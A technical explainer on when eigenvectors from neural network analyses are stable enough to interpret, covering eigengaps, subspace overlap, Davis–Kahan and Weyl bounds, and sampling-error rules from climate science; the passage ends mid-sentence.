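# When eigenvectors found in neural network analyses are stable enough to interpret

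## What are eigen-directions, and why would anyone interpret them?

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. When an input passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Neither the parameters nor the activations come with labels, and there are far too many to inspect one at a time. Researchers often summarise them in a square matrix, compute the few directions along which it acts most strongly, called its leading eigenvectors, and try to describe what each one represents. Whether to believe these descriptions depends first on whether repeating the analysis would give the same directions, and sometimes it would not.

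### From a cloud of points to an eigendecomposition

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, and its eigenvalue is the factor of the stretch. For example, a cloud of points in the plane, centred on the origin, has a two-by-two covariance matrix with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and their covariance in the other two entries. If both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4, points that are high on one coordinate tend to be high on the other, and the cloud forms an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so both vectors are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. Vectors off these two lines change direction when multiplied by the matrix. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix lie along the axes of the ellipse, and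 the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes, so the long axis here accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. A symmetric d-by-d matrix A has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of unit length, u₁ to u_d, and it is the sum of the pieces they define:

A = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + … + λ_d u_d u_dᵀ

Keeping only the k terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute size gives the best k-term approximation to A under a broad family of error measures, as *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) notes. This is why analysts look at the largest terms. But the result is only about approximation, so it gives no reason to expect any single term to match a human concept.

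### Four matrices and what interpreters hope to read from them

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each of its eigenvectors specifies a way to change all the parameters together, and the eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along that change. Researchers interpret the top eigenvectors in the hope that they pick out the parameter changes that matter most to what the network has learned. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) encouraged this hope by reporting that, in networks that sort inputs into k classes, the Hessian has about k large eigenvalues and many small ones. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) used top Hessian eigenvectors, collected at successive points in training, as an interpretable basis for splitting up the loss. It cautions that the very top ones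 probably reflect the optimiser's local oscillation rather than any concept, and its method discards directions along which the loss did not fall overall. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) treats the link between dominant Hessian directions and the features a model uses for prediction as a hypothesis, because a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can rotate those features, mix them, or add unrelated directions of high curvature.

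The gradient kernel describes inputs instead of parameters. Each input has a list of numbers recording how the network's output would respond to a small change in each parameter, and the kernel's entry for two inputs is the inner product of their lists. If these lists are the rows of a matrix J, the kernel is JJᵀ, and each of its eigenvectors assigns one number to each input. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, conjectured that these numbers track properties the network has learned to detect, such as whether the next word is a noun. The kernel is closely related to the Hessian, which JᵀJ approximates up to weights that depend on the loss. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that theorists use this kernel to define a "feature" exactly but in a form that is hard to interpret, while interpretability researchers use the word for something recognisable that they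 seldom define mathematically.

A layer's activation covariance is the covariance of its activation vectors, recorded over many inputs. It is the previous section's ellipse in thousands of dimensions, and its eigenvectors are the principal components. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 275 characters, averaged the activations for each role, and computed the principal components of the averages. The paper interprets the first component as running from role-playing to Assistant-like, with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. Lower components were harder to name, and the paper puts a question mark after every label for the third.

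A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a label off the activation vector h. In *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, Huang (2025) took the top k eigenvectors of Γ = E[hhᵀ], the average of hhᵀ over inputs, as the candidate probe subspace, where the label should be readable. Γ is a second moment rather than a covariance because Huang does not subtract the mean activation, arguing that this would remove structure related to the label. That reason is doubtful, because Γ equals the covariance plus the mean multiplied by its own transpose, so centring removes the overall mean but preserves any difference between the classes. The label also does not enter the formula for Γ, so the top eigenvectors help a probe only where the classes differ along directions in which activations are large.

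### What an eigenvector leaves open

If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, with the same eigenvalue. The matrix determines only the line through both, which is called the eigen-direction. In *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022) point out that k eigenvectors therefore have 2ᵏ equally valid choices of sign. The software chooses the signs. They found that two standard Python libraries, NumPy and SciPy, tend to return eigenvectors of the same matrix that differ in sign or basis, and that a SciPy routine for large sparse matrices gives different results from one call to the next because it starts from a random vector.

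An eigenvector's arbitrary sign causes few problems for interpretation if the claim is about the line the eigenvector lies on, not which way it points. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) interpret the two ends of a component in an image network as opposite concepts, and this interpretation still holds if the sign is flipped. Flipping the sign would invalidate a claim that one concept is the "positive" one. Averaging eigenvectors over several runs without first aligning their signs can cancel out a direction even if every run finds it.

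Eigenvectors are even less determined when eigenvalues are equal. A round two-dimensional cloud of data with variance 5 in every direction has no long axis, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. In general, if the columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the subspace belonging to one repeated eigenvalue, then so are the columns of VQ for any rotation or reflection Q. The matrix VVᵀ, which projects vectors onto the subspace, is the same for every such basis. Eigenvalues measured from data are almost never exactly equal, but they often lie closer together than the error in the matrix. Such a near-degenerate cluster behaves much like an exact tie, in that the data determine the subspace but noise determines the axes within it.

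### Comparing subspaces instead of vectors

When only a subspace is determined, a fair comparison has to be between subspaces. Pick one unit vector from each of two k-dimensional subspaces so that the angle between them is as small as possible; this is the first principal angle. Repeat among the vectors perpendicular to those already picked, until there are k angles θ₁ to θ_k. In practice one writes an orthonormal basis of each subspace as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles. The subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine:

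overlap = (1/k) ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² = (1/k)(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones, and indifferent to the choice of basis. If both subspaces are built from a common set of perpendicular axes, the sum before division by k simply counts the axes they share, as a toy example in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) works out.

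Individual eigenvectors can change between data sets even when the subspace they span does not. For example, suppose the true matrix is diagonal with entries 5, 5 and 1. In one data set, sampling error raises the first entry to 5.1, so the first axis is the top eigenvector and the second axis is next. In another, the error raises the second entry instead, and the order swaps. An analyst who compares components by rank then finds a cosine of 0 for both component 1 and component 2. In a third data set, the error is a covariance of 0.1 between the first two coordinates. The top eigenvalues are now 5.1 and 4.9, and their eigenvectors are equal blends of the two axes, at 45 degrees to the earlier ones, so any names the analyst gave to the axes no longer apply. In all three data sets, the top two eigenvectors span the same plane, and the subspace overlap is exactly 1.

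The overlap expected by chance depends on the dimensions. In d dimensions, the squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1 and by symmetry average 1/d each, so a k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of the vector's squared length on average. Two random planes in three-dimensional space overlap by 2/3 on average, which makes the score of 1 above less striking than it looks. Fernandez and colleagues proved that k/d is the exact expected value, and for this reason preferred overlap to measures that depend on individual angles and fall to zero in high dimensions. For subspaces of unequal dimensions k₁ and k₂, the expected sum of squares is k₁k₂/d. One of Lin's experiments compared 56 eigenvectors with a 28-dimensional family of known features in a space of 841 inputs, which gives an expected chance score of about 1.86. Random controls scored 1.83 and 1.80, and the best real match scored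 27.54 out of a possible 28.

In the activation spaces of language models, the baseline overlap is close to zero, so it is easy to beat. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-rank subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared a model's activations on identical text when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described them as cautious. The resulting four-dimensional subspaces for four unrelated topics overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the baseline of 4/5120. But subspaces for formal versus casual style overlapped across topics by 0.801, and the shared persona subspace overlapped the shared style subspace by 0.182, still more than a hundred times the baseline. Subspaces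 taken from the same layer probably have a good deal in common whatever the contrast behind them. Beating the k/d baseline rules out pure noise, but a subspace for a different concept, extracted in the same way, is a harder and more informative comparison.

### Four meanings of "stable"

An author who calls a direction stable may have any of four comparisons in mind, and a direction can pass one and fail another.

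The first is repetition on new data. An analyst has only a sample matrix, not the population matrix that unlimited data would give, so a fresh sample gives slightly different eigenvectors. "New data" should here mean new draws from the same source, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) shows why. It studies a difference between two mean activations, not an eigenvector, but the same point applies. Two independent extractions in English agreed with a cosine of 0.969. Directions extracted in 30 other languages agreed with the English one at 0.743 on average, and the Swahili direction at only 0.378, although two separate Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Each language has a fairly reproducible direction of its own, so resampling only English text would have shown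 that the English direction was stable without revealing anything about Swahili.

An eigenvector or subspace is stable along training if it changes little as one network trains. A subspace can be stable within a run even when the eigenvectors in it are not. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the top Hessian subspace changed little after an early period, while individual eigenvectors inside it sometimes rotated quickly.

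Networks trained with different random seeds start from different initial values, so the seventeenth neuron of one has no special relation to the seventeenth neuron of another, and their vectors can't be compared directly. They have to be compared through something the networks share, usually the inputs. Eigenvectors of a gradient kernel are easier to match because they already assign numbers to inputs. Lu and colleagues compared three different models by measuring how strongly each role lined up with a given component in each model, then correlating those measurements between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 with Gemma. Gemma's third component was nearly orthogonal to those of the other two.

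Preprocessing is the easiest of the four to overlook. If we record the second coordinate of the earlier cloud, with variances 5 and covariance 4, in units ten times smaller, the top eigenvector turns from 45 degrees to within 5 degrees of the second axis, even though the points have not physically moved. Subtracting the mean, rescaling each coordinate or dropping outliers can shift the eigenvector just as much, and collecting more data will not reveal these effects.

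None of the four makes a direction meaningful. When any two positively correlated quantities are rescaled to unit variance, the top eigenvector of their covariance is (1, 1)/√2. That direction is perfectly stable but shows only that the correlation is positive. Interpreting a direction therefore requires other evidence. Dey and colleagues tested their method on artificial image filters that varied in frequency, phase and angle. Principal components recovered the first two but missed angle, possibly because the components have to be perpendicular. They also warned of confirmation bias, since people notice the change they expect to see along a component. Lu and colleagues intervened by pushing activations along a closely related direction, the difference between the default Assistant's activations and the average role's. This changed how readily the models took on other personas. They recommend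 using that difference rather than the first principal component for work on other models, because the first component is not guaranteed to capture the same contrast there.

Eigenvectors can also be meaningful even if they change from one training run to another. Lin examined a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 29. Such networks solve this task with waves at a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. In the run Lin analysed, the frequencies were 1 and 12. A network trained from another seed would generally have eigenvectors that trace different waves, but they would still be the waves that network computes with.

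## Why does a small eigengap make an eigenvector unreliable?

In the previous section's toy matrix, two eigenvalues were equal, and an error of 0.1 turned their eigenvectors by 45 degrees. If those eigenvalues had been 5 and 1, the same error would have turned the eigenvectors by about 1.4 degrees. A covariance matrix helps show why, because its top eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance. If the variances along two perpendicular axes are 10 and 1, the variance falls by 9 from the first axis to the second, so an error of 0.1 barely shifts the direction of greatest variance. If the variances are 10 and 9.9, they differ by no more than the error. Every direction in the plane then has nearly the same variance, and the error largely determines which one appears to have the most.

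### How an error mixes eigenvectors

Let A be the population matrix, with unit eigenvectors v₁ to v_d and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The analyst has only A + E, where E is a symmetric error matrix. Most of E usually comes from working with a finite sample, and some can come from rounding or from shortcuts in the computation. Suppose that E is small and that λ_i differs from every other eigenvalue. The eigenvector then changes to v_i + w and its eigenvalue to λ_i + μ, with w and μ both small:

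(A + E)(v_i + w) = (λ_i + μ)(v_i + w)

The terms Av_i and λ_i v_i cancel. Dropping Ew and μw, which are products of two small quantities, leaves

Aw + Ev_i = λ_i w + μv_i

Taking the inner product of both sides with v_i gives μ = v_i·Ev_i, the change in the eigenvalue. Taking it with a different eigenvector v_j gives λ_j(v_j·w) + v_j·Ev_i = λ_i(v_j·w), which rearranges to

v_j·w = (v_j·Ev_i) / (λ_i − λ_j)

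This is the amount of v_j that the error mixes into v_i. The numerator, the coupling, measures how strongly the error pushes v_i towards v_j. The denominator is the difference between their eigenvalues, so halving that difference doubles the amount mixed in. The change in the eigenvalue is not divided by this difference.

In *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)*, Bamieh (2020) obtains the same formula by solving for all the eigenvectors at once. The calculation above assumes that the eigenvector changes smoothly with the error. In *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019) prove that this holds when the eigenvalue is simple, meaning that no other eigenvalue equals it.

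When a matrix changes slightly, each eigenvector gains a small component along every other eigenvector, and the size of the total change is the square root of the sum of the squares of these components. The component along the eigenvector with the nearest eigenvalue is often the largest, but in a space of thousands of dimensions, thousands of tiny components along eigenvectors with distant eigenvalues can add up to as much change as one large component.

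### An exact answer in two dimensions

The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it breaks down in the very case that matters here, when the gap is as small as the coupling. Two dimensions allow an exact answer. Let A be diagonal with entries λ₁ and λ₂, and let E have 0.1 in both off-diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. Write the new top eigenvector as (cos θ, sin θ). Multiplying it by A + E must give a vector with no component along the perpendicular direction (−sin θ, cos θ), which requires

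0.1 cos 2θ = ½(λ₁ − λ₂) sin 2θ, or tan 2θ = 0.2 / (λ₁ − λ₂)

| Eigenvalues of A | Exact turn | First-order estimate | Top eigenvalue of A + E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 0.6° | 0.6° | 10.001 |
| 10 and 9 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 10.010 |
| 10 and 9.9 | 31.7° | 45° | 10.062 |
| 10 and 10 | 45° | none (division by zero) | 10.100 |

An eigengap is large or small only relative to the error. Dividing every entry of A and E by a thousand shrinks the gap and the error equally and leaves the angles unchanged.

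With an exact tie, the eigenvectors turn 45 degrees however small the error, so an off-diagonal entry of one trillionth would have the same effect as 0.1. Bamieh's treatment of repeated eigenvalues explains why. A does not determine a unique eigenvector basis for the tied subspace. When an error is added, the basis becomes the eigenvectors of the error restricted to that subspace. Here these are (1, 1) and (1, −1), but a different error could have produced different axes. Symmetry can produce exact ties in a population matrix, which a later section covers.

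### Eigenvalues barely notice

The last column of the table changes far less than the angles do. Weyl's inequality, which Parusiński and Rainer (2026) trace to a paper of 1912, guarantees this. If both matrices list their eigenvalues in descending order, then for every rank i

|λ_i(A + E) − λ_i(A)| ≤ ‖E‖

where ‖E‖ is the operator norm, 0.1 in the example. For the top eigenvalue the proof takes two lines, which the lecture notes *Notes on matrix perturbation and Davis-Kahan sin(Θ) theorem* set out. The top eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is the largest value of u·Au over unit vectors u. Adding E changes u·Au by at most ‖E‖ for every u, so the maximum can't rise or fall by more than that. A similar description of the lower eigenvalues, as maxima and minima over subspaces, extends the argument to every rank, as *Eigenvalue Inequalities for Hermitian Matrices* (2021) shows.

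The inequality does not depend on the eigengap, but it does require symmetry. Greenbaum and colleagues discuss a two-by-two matrix with rows (0, 1) and (τ, 0), whose eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of τ. Raising τ from zero to one millionth moves each eigenvalue by one thousandth, which is a thousand times the change in τ. The Hessian, the gradient kernel, the activation covariance and the second moment behind a probe are all symmetric, so their eigenvalues do not have this problem.

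An error in a matrix can change its eigenvectors without changing its eigenvalues. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), a monograph on eigenvector methods in statistics, gives an example from Hsu in which A is diagonal with entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and the error turns it into the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and ε off it. Both matrices have the same eigenvalues, but their eigenvectors lie 45 degrees apart for any ε above zero. Identical eigenvalue plots from two training runs or two data sets are therefore no evidence that their eigenvectors agree.

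### Bounds that hold for any error

Outside two dimensions there is seldom an exact formula for the turn, but there is a limit on it. Davis and Kahan published the classic one in 1970. For a single eigenvector it follows from an identity that resembles the first-order formula and involves no approximation. Let ṽ_j be the eigenvectors of A + E and λ̃_j their eigenvalues. Since E is the difference between A + E and A,

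ṽ_j·Ev_i = ṽ_j·(A + E)v_i − ṽ_j·Av_i = (λ̃_j − λ_i)(ṽ_j·v_i)

Square both sides and add them up over every j except i. The left side comes to at most ‖E‖², because the ṽ_j are perpendicular unit vectors and Ev_i is no longer than ‖E‖. On the right, the squares of ṽ_j·v_i add up to sin²θ, where θ is the angle between v_i and its counterpart ṽ_i. If every λ̃_j other than λ̃_i lies at least δ from λ_i, then

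sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

The awkward part is δ, which measures the distance from an eigenvalue of one matrix to the eigenvalues of the other. A statistician who wants to assume something about the population and deduce something about the sample has to control both sets. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, removed this inconvenience. Their bound uses only the population eigengap, the distance from λ_i to the nearest other eigenvalue of A:

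sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / eigengap

We can prove the bound by finding upper and lower limits on the length of the vector (A − λ_i)ṽ_i. Because ṽ_i is an eigenvector of A + E, this vector equals (λ̃_i − λ_i)ṽ_i − Eṽ_i. Both terms have length at most ‖E‖, the first by Weyl's inequality, so the vector has length at most 2‖E‖. For the lower limit, we split ṽ_i into its components along the eigenvectors of A. Multiplying by A − λ_i removes the component along v_i and scales the length of each of the others by at least the eigengap. Those other components have a combined length of sin θ, so the vector is at least as long as the eigengap times sin θ. Therefore sin θ is at most 2‖E‖ divided by the eigengap. The factor of 2 appears because the bound allows for both the error acting on the eigenvector and the shift in its eigenvalue.

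The newer bound is more convenient than the older theorem because it needs no side condition about the sample eigenvalues, but it is no tighter wherever it is below 1. By Weyl's inequality, δ is at least the eigengap minus ‖E‖, so the older theorem already gives sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (eigengap − ‖E‖) whenever the gap exceeds the error. If the gap is ten times the error, the older theorem limits sin θ to 0.11 and the newer bound limits it to 0.20. Davis and Kahan also had a theorem that used only the population gap, but it limits sin 2θ, which is close to zero both when the eigenvector has hardly turned and when it has turned by nearly 90 degrees.

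Yu and colleagues show by example that the constant 2 in the bound cannot be made smaller. In the simplest version of their example, A is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and A + E is diagonal with entries 2 − ε and 2, for a small positive ε. The eigengap is 2 and the error has norm 1 + ε, so the bound is 2(1 + ε)/2 = 1 + ε. The top eigenvector moves from the first axis to the second, so sin θ is 1. The bound approaches this value as ε approaches 0.

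This error is diagonal, however. Like the swap in the previous section, it reverses the order of the eigen-directions without turning either. The bound is looser for small turns. In a second example from the same paper, rotating the eigenvectors of the matrix with entries 3 and 1 through an angle whose sine is ε requires an error of norm 2ε. The bound gives 2ε for that sine, twice the true value.

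### Clusters of eigenvalues

When k neighbouring eigenvalues lie close together and far from the rest, their eigenvectors mix heavily with one another, but the subspace they span hardly moves. In the first-order formula, swapping i and j reverses the sign of the denominator, so if v_i gains a small amount c of v_j, then v_j loses the same amount of v_i. The matrix that projects onto the subspace is the sum of v_i v_iᵀ over the cluster. The gain changes this sum by c(v_j v_iᵀ + v_i v_jᵀ) and the loss changes it by the negative of the same expression, so the two cancel. The subspace moves only through mixing with eigenvectors outside the cluster, which is small because the denominators there are large. Greenbaum and colleagues therefore suggest studying the average of a cluster's eigenvalues and its joint subspace when the individual eigenvalues are close or equal.

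Yu and colleagues' theorem covers this case too. The relevant gap is now the distance from the cluster to the nearest eigenvalue outside it, and distances inside the cluster do not enter. Written with the principal angles θ₁ to θ_k between the old subspace and the new one, the bound is

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k) ≤ 2√k ‖E‖ / eigengap

Squaring this and dividing by k turns it into a guarantee about the subspace overlap:

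overlap ≥ 1 − 4(‖E‖ / eigengap)²

A gap ten times the error guarantees an overlap of at least 0.96, whatever the size of the cluster. For a matrix with eigenvalues 10, 9.9 and 1 and an error of norm 0.1, the top two eigenvectors span a plane whose overlap with the true plane is at least 0.9995. The top eigenvector alone has no such guarantee, because an error of that size can swap the first two eigenvectors.

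The guarantee applies only if there is a clear gap between the eigenvalues of the top k directions and the rest. If the eigenvalues are 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the plane of the top two is as unreliable as any single direction in it. This problem is easy to miss when k is large. If an analyst keeps 50 directions and the fiftieth is swapped with the fifty-first, the overlap is still 49/50, or 0.98, although one direction is completely wrong. The largest principal angle would be 90 degrees, so checking it would expose the swap.

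The guide to LAPACK, a widely used linear algebra library, draws the same distinction between a cluster's subspace and its individual eigenvectors for rounding error. It bounds the error by the product of the machine's relative precision, the matrix norm ‖A‖, and a factor that depends on the size of the matrix. This can matter in neural network analyses, which often run in single precision, where relative rounding error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the top eigenvalue is a million, rounding alone can produce an error of around 0.06. The computation might then fail to separate eigenvalues of 1 and 1.01, even with unlimited data.

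### Singular vectors

Some analyses start from a rectangular matrix M, such as a layer's weights or a table with one activation vector per row. The singular value decomposition writes M as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the singular values σ are positive and in descending order, the left singular vectors u are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the right singular vectors v. Wedin extended the Davis–Kahan theorem to this setting in 1972. In the version that *Spectral Methods for Data Science* proves, if ‖E‖ is smaller than σ_k − σ_{k+1}, then the largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces of the top k singular vectors satisfies

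sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1} − ‖E‖)

for the left and the right vectors alike. The close resemblance to the symmetric case has a simple explanation. Put M and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks of a larger square matrix, with zeros in the other two blocks. The result is symmetric, its nonzero eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values, and each of the matching eigenvectors stacks a u on top of a v, up to sign and scale. Results about symmetric matrices then carry over to M.

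Yu and colleagues offer a variant here as well, with a condition on the population singular values only, but its bound can be much looser. They work with MᵀM, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, and the error in that product can be as large as (2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖. A dominant first singular value therefore inflates the bound for everything below it. For example, if the singular values are 100, 10 and 9 and the error has norm 0.1, Wedin's theorem limits sin θ for the plane of the top two to 0.11. The variant gives a bound above 2 for a quantity that cannot exceed √2, so it provides no information. Wedin's theorem is the better choice when one component of a data table is much larger than the rest.

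### What the bounds can and cannot settle

All of these results allow for the worst error of a given size. A bound above 1 doesn't prove that an eigenvector is unstable, because the sine of an angle never exceeds 1. For the eigenvalues 10 and 9.9 in the table, Yu and colleagues' bound is 2, but the true sine is 0.53. The original theorem may not apply in such cases. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) points out that if the error is too large or the gap too small, there may be no interval that contains the chosen eigenvalues of both matrices and excludes the others. Showing that a direction is unstable requires direct evidence, such as the angle between its estimates from two separate samples.

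The actual change can also be much smaller than the worst case, because an error that does not couple two eigenvectors does not mix them. For example, adding independent noise of variance 10 to every coordinate of the data changes the covariance matrix from A to A plus 10 times the identity matrix, an error of norm 10. Every eigenvalue rises by 10 and no eigenvector moves, yet with an eigengap of 1, the bound would be 20.

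Random errors couple any two particular eigenvectors only weakly. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) considers an n-by-n symmetric error whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its norm is about 2√n, but its coupling between two fixed directions grows no faster than log n. Suppose n = 10,000 and A has eigenvalues 100,000 and 99,000, with all the others zero. The error has norm 200 and the gap is 1,000, so Yu and colleagues' bound on the sine of the turn is 0.4, which corresponds to nearly 24 degrees. By the first-order formula, the perturbed top eigenvector typically has a component of about 1/1,000 along the original second eigenvector and about 1/100,000 along each of the remaining 9,998. Those 9,998 components combine, as the square root of the sum of their squares, to about another 1/1,000. The total turn therefore has a sine of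 about 0.0014, nearly 300 times smaller than the bound, and an angle of less than a tenth of a degree.

Tran and Vu set out to close this distance. They calculate that a guarantee of 0.01 from the classical theorem takes a gap of about 157 times the error. Their figure includes a factor of π/2 that allows for chosen eigenvalues scattered among the others; for a group with no outside eigenvalues among them, about 100 times is enough. Earlier work had already improved the theorem for random errors. *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) describes one such result, about ten years older, for matrices with few nonzero eigenvalues. Tran and Vu's own bound applies to any error, provided the gap is at least four times its norm and at most a quarter of λ_p, the smallest eigenvalue in the chosen top group. Apart from constants and a logarithm, it is the sum of two terms:

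‖E‖ / λ_p + (largest coupling among the leading eigenvectors) / eigengap

This bound divides the full norm of the error by the eigenvalue instead of the gap, and divides only the coupling by the gap, which is much closer to how the first-order formula works. But its constants are large. In the example above, with a largest coupling of 2, the full bound comes to about 0.5, slightly worse than the simple one. It improves on the simple bound as matrices grow, because the norm of a random error then rises much faster than its couplings. Sampling error in a covariance matrix differs from this kind of noise because it is larger along directions in which the data vary more.

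An analyst never sees the population eigengap, but Weyl's inequality gives a lower limit on it. The error E can move each of the two eigenvalues that define the gap by at most ‖E‖, so the population gap is at least the sample gap minus 2‖E‖. With a sample gap of 1 and an error of 0.1, the population gap is at least 0.8, and the bound on sin θ is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Swapping the two matrices gives a slightly tighter bound. Yu and colleagues' theorem holds for any two symmetric matrices, so the sample matrix can take the place of A and the population matrix that of A + E. The denominator is then the sample gap, and the bound is 0.2.

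Either way, the bound is informative only if the sample gap exceeds 2‖E‖. A gap no larger than that can appear even when the true eigenvalues are equal. In the last row of the table, for example, an error of 0.1 turns an exact tie at 10 into sample eigenvalues of 10.1 and 9.9. To tell whether a visible gap in a plot of eigenvalues is real, you therefore need to compare it with an estimate of ‖E‖. For a covariance matrix, that estimate depends mainly on how many inputs were used to compute the matrix.

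## How much data does a trustworthy principal component need?

Climate scientists faced this question long before anyone computed the principal components of a neural network. They record monthly air pressure at many points on a grid and treat each month's map as one data vector. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are spatial patterns called empirical orthogonal functions. Edward Lorenz introduced the method to meteorology in 1956, as Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) recount in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, and researchers commonly came to read physical meaning into single patterns. But forty winters provide only about 160 monthly maps, and researchers can't collect more data from past winters.

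### Error bars on eigenvalues

North, Bell and colleagues (1982), in *Sampling Errors in the Estimation of Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, supplied a rule of thumb for when to distrust a pattern. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is a variance, and with n independent Gaussian samples, the estimate of a variance λ has a standard error of

δλ = λ√(2/n)

because the square of a standard Gaussian variable has variance 2, and averaging n such squares divides that variance by n. The rule is to draw a bar of this length above and below each eigenvalue. Eigenvalues whose bars overlap form an "effective multiplet", the climate scientists' name for a near-degenerate cluster, and an analyst should keep or drop the whole group. For example, with 200 samples, eigenvalues of 10 and 9 have bars of 1 and 0.9, which overlap. With 1,000 samples the bars shrink to 0.45 and 0.40 and no longer touch.

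The rule is more lenient than it looks. Suppose two population eigenvalues are exactly equal and far from all the others. Sampling error splits them, and for Gaussian data the chance that their error bars don't overlap is about 37 per cent (1/e) at any large sample size. When that happens, the rule accepts two eigenvectors whose directions within their plane are entirely random. Widening the bars to two standard errors reduces this chance to about 2 per cent.

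### From eigenvalues to angles

North's rule concerns eigenvalues, whereas an interpreter wants to know how far the eigenvector has turned. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005) worked this out in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*. With sampling error, the coupling in the previous section's first-order formula is the sample covariance between the data's coordinates along v_i and v_j. The true covariance is zero, and the sample value strays from it with a standard deviation of √(λ_iλ_j/n). Dividing by λ_i − λ_j, as in that formula, and writing r for the ratio of the smaller eigenvalue to the larger, gives the typical angle in radians:

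angle ≈ √r / ((1 − r)√n)

| Eigenvalue ratio r | Angle at n = 1,000 | Angle at n = 100,000 | Samples for an angle of 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6° | 0.3° | 260 |
| 0.9 | 17° | 1.7° | 12,000 |
| 0.99 | formula fails | 18° | 1.3 million |

The formula holds only for small angles. For r = 0.99 and n = 1,000, it gives more than three radians, which means only that the two directions are close to arbitrary within their plane. When r is near 1, a tenfold smaller gap between the eigenvalues requires about 100 times as many samples.

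The same formula gives a typical error of about 20 degrees for an eigenvector that only just passes North's rule, however large n is. When the error bars barely avoid overlapping, the gap between the eigenvalues is about 2√2 λ/√n, so the typical angle is 1/(2√2) radians. Quadrelli and colleagues describe an eigenvector that meets the criterion as fairly reliable, since its expected correlation with the true one is about 0.94. That may be good enough for a weather map, but it is weaker support for a claim that a direction represents one concept, because about 12 per cent of the vector's squared length lies outside the true direction.

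Each angle in the table accounts for mixing with only one other eigenvector. The squared angles add up over all the other eigenvectors, so a component with neighbours on both sides is less certain than the first component at the same spacing. The formula also uses population eigenvalues, which are unknown. Sampling tends to raise the largest eigenvalues and lower the smallest, so using sample eigenvalues instead will often overstate the gaps and understate the angles.

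Quadrelli and colleagues applied the formula to 42 years of winter maps of the Northern Hemisphere. For sea-level pressure, mixing with the second pattern rotated the first by about 8 degrees. After mixing with all of the first 15 patterns, its expected correlation with the true pattern was about 0.98. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, several kilometres up, the leading eigenvalues were closer together and the correlation was about 0.94. They then drew two versions of each leading pattern, adding errors of typical size with opposite signs. Over the Atlantic, the two sea-level maps were nearly identical, but one upper-air map had features stretched from west to east and the other looked like a wave. A meteorologist could easily have given the two upper-air maps different physical explanations. They estimated that the upper-air pattern would need three times as many independent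 months of data to be as reliable as the sea-level one.

### Samples that are not independent

The n in these formulas counts independent samples, and one month's weather resembles the next. Quadrelli and colleagues therefore replaced n with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between successive months. It enters as a square because a covariance is an average of products, and for Gaussian data the products are less strongly correlated than the values themselves. The 168 months in the record counted as about 150 in the lower atmosphere and about 110 in the stratosphere, where conditions persist for longer.

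Tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, depend on one another much more heavily. All the tokens of a document share its topic, language and style, and the model computes each activation vector partly from the tokens before it. As a simple model, suppose that documents are independent, each contains m tokens, and any two tokens from one document have correlation ρ along the directions of interest. The argument about products then gives, for N tokens in total,

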